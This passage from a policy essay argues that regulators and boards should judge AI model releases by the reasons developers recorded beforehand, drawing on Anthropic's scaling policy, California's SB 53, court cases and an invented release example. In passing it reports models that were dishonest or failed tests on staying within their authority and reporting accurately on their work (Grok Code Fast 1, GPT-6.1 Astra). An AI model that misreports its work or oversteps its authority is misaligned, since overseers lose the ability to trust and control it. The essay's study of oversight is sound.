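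Some people relied on the framework itself. In comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said Anthropic had broken "a meaningful promise" by dropping its commitment to pause, and that people had made career decisions because of that commitment. Another wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what. The old policy did contain an escape clause in case a competitor pressed ahead without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think Anthropic still gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

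These critics may have a good complaint, but the contemporaneous-reasons rule would not help them. It would stop Anthropic from changing its explanation of a past release, but Anthropic could still change its policy for future releases.

### "What matters is whether the model is safe"

The rule does not apply to decisions about whether a model should stay available. Many people will think a company's reasons for releasing a model don't matter, because they don't change whether the model is dangerous. This is a sound objection to using the rule to decide whether to keep a model available.

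The objection is less convincing for judging the release, because nobody can directly observe whether a model is safe. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also had ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If the developer cannot tell how dangerous its model is, a regulator has to judge largely by how sensibly the developer handled the uncertainty.

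A company's reasons for a release also help predict how it will handle the next one. A company that hardly tested its model and was lucky will probably use the same methods again. A regulator who looked only at the result would have no cause to intervene until a release caused harm.

### Knowledge that arrives after the release

Developers learn so much after a release that their original evidence is out of date within months, so judging them on it may seem perverse. An agency regulating a new technology has the same problem and can respond by making a new decision. A developer can do so more easily, because it does not need a public comment period before it changes a safeguard or restricts access.

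A developer should still keep the two decisions apart when it reviews itself. When Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between Risk Reports, its policy requires the next report to discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision appears reasonable "in light of any noteworthy new information". Using new information this way is good for learning from a mistake, but it is a poor way to judge the people who made the decision, because it invites the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

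For the same reason, the rule should limit critics as well as developers. If the company may not defend the release with an argument it found afterwards, critics should not call its original reasoning careless because of a danger that competent testers could not have found. They could still cite that danger as a reason to withdraw the model.

### Vague reasons and Anthropic's two frameworks

Anything a company writes about a release may later become evidence against it, so its lawyers have reason to prefer vague language. The company also has reason to promise less in its framework, so that it has fewer commitments it could break. California's fines are a modest threat, since legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee's analysis. Lawsuits by investors or victims could cost far more.

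Anthropic's recent changes give this objection some support. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) said the new framework would satisfy the law, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and says it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. If she is right, Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments out of the document that California can enforce.

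Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for having two documents. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage, while the voluntary policy addresses threats on the scale of human extinction or global collapse. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which are not among the risk categories in version 3 of the policy. But these differences in scope do not explain why the compliance framework would lack binding safeguards.

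Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and turned some of the company's future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. This is weaker evidence for the objection than it appears, because the burden of keeping the promise seems to have mattered more than the risk of a lawsuit over its wording. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. By the time Anthropic made the change, the document that SB 53 required it to follow was its compliance framework. Anthropic explained the change by saying that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

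Promises about future models also differ from explanations of past releases, and version 3 weakened the promises while expanding the explanations. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why, which none of the three state laws requires. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest because an unwelcome finding will no longer commit the company to a pause. Williams and Freund also prefer an honest account of the company's limits to promises it would not keep, but point out that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

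Some of the policy's language has become more precise since February. Version 3.0 included a threshold for AI that could "compress" two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either progress in AI or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified it in April. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also counted the threshold as met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic still listed that version as current in early December.

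Precise rules have sometimes led to looser ones. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but it loosened a rule the company had admitted breaking.

AI companies' safety frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Legal liability might make frameworks vaguer still, but the low scores show that a lack of regulation is not enough to make companies write detailed ones.

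Federal agencies write more under the contemporaneous-reasons rule because a court may overturn a decision if the agency leaves out an important reason. SB 53 mostly punishes a company for what it says, so cautious lawyers will delete sentences. The agencies' experience suggests that the lawyers would have to add some back if omissions also counted against the company. A regulator could treat a reason too vague to test as an omission.

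This reply depends on how severe the consequences of an inadequate explanation are. Karnofsky felt pressure to reach the convenient answer because the other answer might have halted the company's work. If developers had to withdraw a model whenever their explanation was inadequate, they would have a similar incentive to make the evidence look better than it was. If they only had to explain the decision again, they would feel less of this pressure, but they might also be less careful.

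### Trade secrets and security

A full explanation may help competitors copy a model or criminals misuse it. Suppose the company in the example released its model because a filter stopped most hacking requests, but knew of a method that still got past it. An honest account of the remaining risk would have to mention the method, and publishing the details would tell novices how to use it.

In most cases the company could give the reason without the dangerous detail. It could say that it knew of one reliable way around the filter and thought few novices would find it, then put the method in a confidential record. Legislators made a similar compromise when they amended SB 53 to keep summaries of internal-use assessments confidential.

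Outsiders can't check a confidential record themselves, so they have to trust whoever reads it. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who would see nearly everything and publish their views, including on whether the redactions were justified. But the policy requires this review only when a report covers extremely capable models and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Williams and Freund call these conditions narrow. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewer, which makes the process somewhat less dependent on the executives.

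Developers may also fight disclosure in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and violate the company's freedom of speech.

### Compelled explanations and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient standard to required disclosures of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's services. A test result might qualify, but a developer's explanation of why it considered a risk acceptable is harder to classify because it includes a judgment.

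In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state on their content rules, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state argued that these were ordinary commercial disclosures. The court held that the reports made companies take positions on controversial political questions, so the law had to meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and would probably fail it. California later settled and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

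The Ninth Circuit had decided a closer case, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a few weeks earlier. It concerned another California law, which required online businesses to assess whether new features might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. The assessment had to come before the launch, as a release decision does. The court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional, even though the reports would be confidential, because it made businesses judge which speech was harmful. But the court also suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be lawful.

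That distinction would help a law about releases if the risks were cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer can explain why its model gives little help to a hacker without taking a position on a political controversy. If the law also demanded reasons about political persuasion or misinformation, it would look much more like the one in *X Corp.*

Later litigation over climate disclosures leaves the limits uncertain. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law that required large companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but refused to block another that required them to report their emissions. The order did not explain the difference and applied only during the appeal, so it does not show that judges accept required numbers more readily than required assessments.

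The burden of explaining matters too. Florida and Texas passed laws requiring social media platforms to explain each decision to remove content. One federal appeals court thought Florida's requirement was probably too burdensome, while another upheld the one in Texas. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings for further analysis and said courts should ask whether such requirements unduly burden expression. A frontier developer would have a weaker argument about burden than a platform, because it makes only a few major releases a year, while a platform may remove millions of posts.

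A regulator could also apply the contemporaneous-reasons rule without requiring a new statement. It could let a developer decide what to publish, then refuse to consider any reasons missing from the developer's records from the time. This compels less speech, though a company might argue that it still must explain itself in advance or lose its defence. The company's board could demand written reasons from its executives without raising a First Amendment problem, because the amendment restricts only the government.

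## How a regulator or a board could apply the rule

A regulator or board holding a developer to its original reasons would have to decide how to treat later explanations. It could exclude them all, exclude only those that records from the time don't support, or consider them all but give them less weight. Each option would require a good record of the release decision and a way to check whether that record was true.

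### Three versions of the rule

Under *strict exclusion*, the reviewer reads only the release file, meaning the reasons and evidence the company had put together by the time it approved the release. This is stricter than the Chenery rule, which lets an agency elaborate on a reason it has already given. It resembles the English judge's refusal to read planning inspectors' later statements even if they only clarified a decision. A regulator would need a copy of the file that the company could not alter, but would not have to investigate what anyone had been thinking. A board would warn management that anything missing from the file at approval would not count afterwards.

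Strict exclusion treats a filing mistake as poor judgment. A company may have run a sound test and shown the results to the executive who approved the release, then forgotten to attach them to the record. Companies would protect themselves by attaching everything, as federal agencies have learned to do.

A *presumption against later reasons* is more forgiving. The reviewer excludes a late reason unless the company produces pre-release evidence that the approvers relied on that reason. A dated test report would not be enough unless the company could also show that the approvers had seen it. The D.C. Circuit did something similar in *Olivares* when it accepted an explanation that matched the security agency's earlier files. A regulator would need the power to demand documents, including those that hurt the company's case, because a company that chooses which emails to hand over can make almost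 any reason seem to predate the release. A board can get documents and question staff more easily, but it should assign the review to someone who did not approve the release.

Under *free admission*, the reviewer considers every reason but gives less weight to those that came late, so nobody has to ignore a good argument. A regulator would need enough technical staff to assess each new argument, and would have to explain how much it had discounted each one. Directors would have to do the same with arguments from executives they work with all the time. The discount is hard to apply, because a reviewer who finds a late argument convincing will probably not discount it much, and one who distrusts the company may ignore it altogether. The company would also have less reason to write anything down before the release, since it could wait to see what it had to answer.

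The presumption is the best default for judging a past release, because it rewards companies for recording their reasons early but does not automatically condemn a release over a filing mistake. Strict exclusion suits a board voting on a release, since management can still complete the file and ask again. None of the three versions should limit the evidence a reviewer considers when deciding whether a model should stay available.

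### What the record should contain

Brandes offers a list of ten questions that a decision record should answer. He calls a record sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the material it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. He tested each question by asking which of these things a reader could no longer do without the answer. His examples include an image licence and a clinical trial registry, but the questions also fit a model release:

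| Question, adapted from Brandes | What a developer could write |
|---|---|
| Who claimed what? | The safety claim and the team that made it |
| Why was the answer not obvious? | Conflicting results, gaps in the tests and any dissent |
| What evidence did they use? | Dated test reports, with the exact version of the model |
| Who or what decided? | The person or committee that approved the release |
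| Which rule did they apply, and how? | The framework then in force, its limit and the result beside it |
| What did they decide, and where and for how long does it hold? | Who may use the model, under which safeguards and until when |
| What does the decision not establish? | Risks and uses that the tests did not cover |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Assumptions such as a filter that keeps working |
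| Can someone repeat the decision? | The test settings, and the judgments that nobody can rerun |
| How can someone challenge it? | Where to send an objection, and what evidence would reopen the decision |

To answer the fifth question, xAI would have had to put Grok Code Fast 1's dishonesty rate next to the limit it exceeded. In answering the second, OpenAI would have reported that some testers felt the GPT-4o update was slightly off. People who disagree with a release should write their own dissents, because a manager's summary can make a serious objection sound like a minor reservation.

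The ten questions do not cover when the record was written. Brandes treats that as a separate fact, and his software flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. For a model release, 24 hours is too long, because staff who write down the reasons the next morning already know what they have to justify. The file should be complete before anyone approves the release.

A company also has to know when an update needs a new file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for government agencies that use AI, under which an agency would have to follow new procedures if a model update in effect amended the rule the model applies. A developer could adopt a similar trigger for any update that replaces the underlying model or makes it much more capable. Before launching the new Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google would then have had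 to say whether it was still relying on the old evaluations.

### Why a complete record may still be false

Brandes wrote four automated checks that test whether a decision record has the right structure, includes the fields its subject requires, leaves no important answer blank, and is consistent with itself. He then tested them on a false record, which passed all four. In the true version, three people had labelled an item for a dataset and one had disagreed. Brandes changed the dissent to agreement, removed the remaining doubt and described the decision as unanimous.

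Brandes made up the records and designed the checks himself, so his results do not show how often real organisations falsify their records. But the main point does not depend on his sample, because software that reads only the record cannot compare it with what happened. It has to treat a true record and an equally well-formed false one alike.

Another of his records truthfully described a mistake. Under the rule it cited, a change to a clinical trial was material only if enrolment had begun, but its evidence showed that the trial had not started when the change was made. This record also passed the checks, although a careful reader could have found the error by applying the rule to the evidence. A regulator therefore needs people who will read the files and understand the tests. If it only confirms that a developer has filled in every field, it will miss even the mistakes the developer has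 honestly disclosed.

A reviewer can catch a false record only by checking it against evidence the company did not write. In the first case, the labelling platform's own log would still have shown the dissent. An outside evaluator could also keep its own copy of a model's test results. Companies could deposit the release file with a regulator before the launch, which would prove that the file existed by then, but not that the executives believed it.

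Caputo suggests that courts should defer more to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards. Regulators could likewise accept a developer's test results more readily if independent auditors had checked them. That would give companies a reason to welcome auditors, but an audit of the tests would not show whether the results had influenced the decision to release.

### How people respond to record-keeping

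Asking for records also changes how people behave. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour. In one workplace, employees had become "more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

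23 participants said employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described people who changed records in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. Almost half said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some had seen colleagues become less active or depressed.

These figures are a poor guide to how often such things happen at frontier AI companies. The researchers recruited participants online, most participants had no more than five years' experience, and many of the records were usage logs or customer details rather than reasons for a decision. The audit story comes from one person. Still, staff at an AI company about to launch a valuable model have at least as strong a motive to alter the records.

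A company can store every version of the file, so that changing an entry leaves a trace even if someone later changes it back. It should also keep the file out of performance reviews, because using it there would give engineers whose bonuses depend on a smooth launch another reason to keep quiet about a worrying test.

### The duty of oversight

Directors have their own legal reason to ask for these records. The business judgment rule protects most of their decisions, but Delaware law requires them to watch for serious trouble inside the company. A Delaware judge wrote in *In re Caremark* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need, including whether the company is obeying the law. They can be liable if they make no such effort or if they consciously ignore the system they have. Stockholders rarely win these cases because they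 have to prove bad faith, not just poor supervision.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the stockholders' lawsuit continue because food safety was "mission critical" to the company. In 2021 another Delaware judge let stockholders sue Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. According to the stockholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the directors did not regularly discuss it. One director had told journalists that the board responded quickly to the first crash, but this appeared inconsistent with the board's own records. The case settled for $237.5 million.

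Both rulings allowed a lawsuit to proceed but did not find the directors liable. They also do not create a contemporaneous-reasons rule, since a board that read a release file carefully and then made a bad decision would probably be protected. But they make it risky for directors to rely on their memories, because if the minutes never mention safety, a judge may infer that the board never discussed it.

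Preventing catastrophic misuse would probably count as mission critical for an AI developer. But oversight claims usually concern broken laws, and courts are reluctant to use them to punish directors for taking business risks. SB 53 helps stockholders because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a board that ignores repeated breaches of the framework may also be ignoring breaches of the law.

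### What stockholders can now see

The stockholders in both cases had obtained internal company records before they sued. Delaware law gives stockholders a right to inspect a company's "books and records", a phrase it did not previously define. The law firm Perkins Coie (2025) explains that courts could let stockholders see emails if formal board documents were not enough.

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records. It limits most inspections to a list of formal documents, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Taft's *Delaware Revamps Corporate Law With Senate Bill 21* lists minutes of the board and its committees, and materials provided to the board, among these documents. Morris James notes that if a company lacks some of the listed documents, a court may order it to produce their "functional"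 equivalents. The law also makes an exception for stockholders who show a "compelling need", but Cooley (2025) says it is unclear whether the exception will be so broad that the limit has little effect.

Stockholders therefore have a better chance of seeing a release file if management gave it to the board, and they usually won't be able to get emails between safety engineers. This gives management a reason to keep an awkward file from the directors, but a board that never receives such files is in the position that got Blue Bell's directors into trouble.

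The new limits are more worrying if the formal documents are misleading. In the *Williams* case, the directors' real purpose came out in emails and testimony, not in the formal papers. Stockholders can still get emails once a judge has refused to dismiss their lawsuit, but now they will often have to persuade the judge using only the papers the company prepared for its board.

### OpenAI's safety committee

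OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. These terms are among the conditions OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of Delaware and California to restructure in 2025, as described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Because the committee has this discretion, a reviewer could not work out its reasons just by comparing test results with OpenAI's framework.

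The same agreement says that directors of the for-profit company may consider only its mission on safety and security matters, and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions OpenAI made. Under this restriction, fear of losing revenue would be an improper reason to approve a risky release, even if the directors recorded it on time. The restriction may stop directors from considering revenue, but it also gives any director who does consider it a motive to record a pretext.

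Outsiders know little about how the committee uses its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it could "request delays" until OpenAI met certain conditions. He would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting accurately on its work. Jain's explanation does not show whether the committee made the decision, advised on it or only heard about it afterwards. A regulator applying the rule would need to know who decided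 and which test results they had seen, though the public may not need a transcript of the committee's meetings.

That month the committee also gained Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on model evaluations for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, described his appointment as a way to strengthen oversight. A committee that relies on management's summaries may repeat management's mistakes, but a member with his experience can question the tests themselves.

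### An invented example

The company, model and numbers in this example are invented. Under its framework, the company will not release a model if more than 2 per cent of the model's answers to dangerous requests are harmful. The company may exclude harmful answers that safeguards outside the model block before the user sees them.

Testers send the model 1,000 dangerous requests and get 31 harmful answers, or 3.1 per cent. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because if the true rate were 2 per cent, a test of this size would produce 31 or more harmful answers only about one time in 80. The release file includes the result and a claim that monitoring will block enough of these answers, but no evidence for that claim. Monitoring would have to block at least 11 of the 31 to meet the 2 per cent limit. Real developers also rely on monitoring, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it among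 the company's safeguards.

An executive approves the release. A month later, monitoring misses a harmful answer, and someone uses it to damage a hospital's computer network. The company then presents tests from two weeks before the release, in which monitoring blocked 18 of the 31 harmful answers. It also argues that rivals were already selling models with the same capability. It then fixes the model, repeats the test and gets only 12 harmful answers in 1,000.

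A reviewer judging the original release would treat this evidence as follows:

| Evidence | Strict exclusion | Presumption | Free admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tests from before the release | Excluded, because they were not in the file | Admitted if the executive saw and relied on them | Admitted, with more weight if the executive saw them |
| Rivals sold the same capability | Excluded | Excluded unless earlier records show that the executive relied on it | Admitted, with little weight |
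| 12 in 1,000 after the fix | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted, but says almost nothing about the model as released |

The monitoring tests matter most. If the executive saw them, the results add detail to the reason in the file. The system blocked 18 of the 31 answers, so only 13 in 1,000 would have reached users, which is within the limit. The reviewer could still ask whether 31 answers were enough to test a monitoring system, but the company would have had a serious reason for the release. Under strict exclusion, the company could not rely on that reason because somebody forgot an attachment.

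If the executive never saw the tests, he was only assuming monitoring would work when he approved a model that was over the limit. The tests would suggest that the release was less dangerous than it looked, and might justify a smaller penalty, but they would not show that he had been careful. Under free admission, a reviewer impressed by the 18 blocked answers could easily overlook this.

The argument about rivals is a new reason, and the framework contains no exception for it. The result after the fix came from a different version of the model, so it could not have justified releasing the first one. Both are relevant to whether the fixed model should stay available. The new result is encouraging, since a model with a true rate of 2 per cent would do that well only about once in 25 tests. But if engineers used the same 1,000 requests while fixing the model, it may have improved only on those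 requests. The reviewer should ask for a test with new requests.

If the company cannot show that the executive saw the monitoring tests, the regulator should apply the presumption and find that the company did not justify the original release. It should leave the fixed model available for now, require the company to retire the old version, and give the company 30 days to make a new decision based on a complete file and a new test. If the model fails that test or the company misses the deadline, the company should suspend access. This is a form of remand without vacatur, with a deadline to prevent the kind of delay that followed *Sierra Club v. EPA*.

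The company should also face a penalty for the careless decision, even if the fixed model turns out to be safe. The regulator could fine it and require an outside reviewer to check its next release file before launch. If the executive had seen the tests, the regulator could simply have the company add them to the file, with a dated note that they had been missing. If emails showed that he would have released the model whatever the test results, the regulator should treat the stated reason as a pretext and impose a heavier penalty.

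California could not order all of this under SB 53, which provides for fines but does not provide for ordering a new release decision. The company's board could, without a new law, make the same finding, require the same tests, and bar that executive from approving another model over the limit without a vote of the directors.
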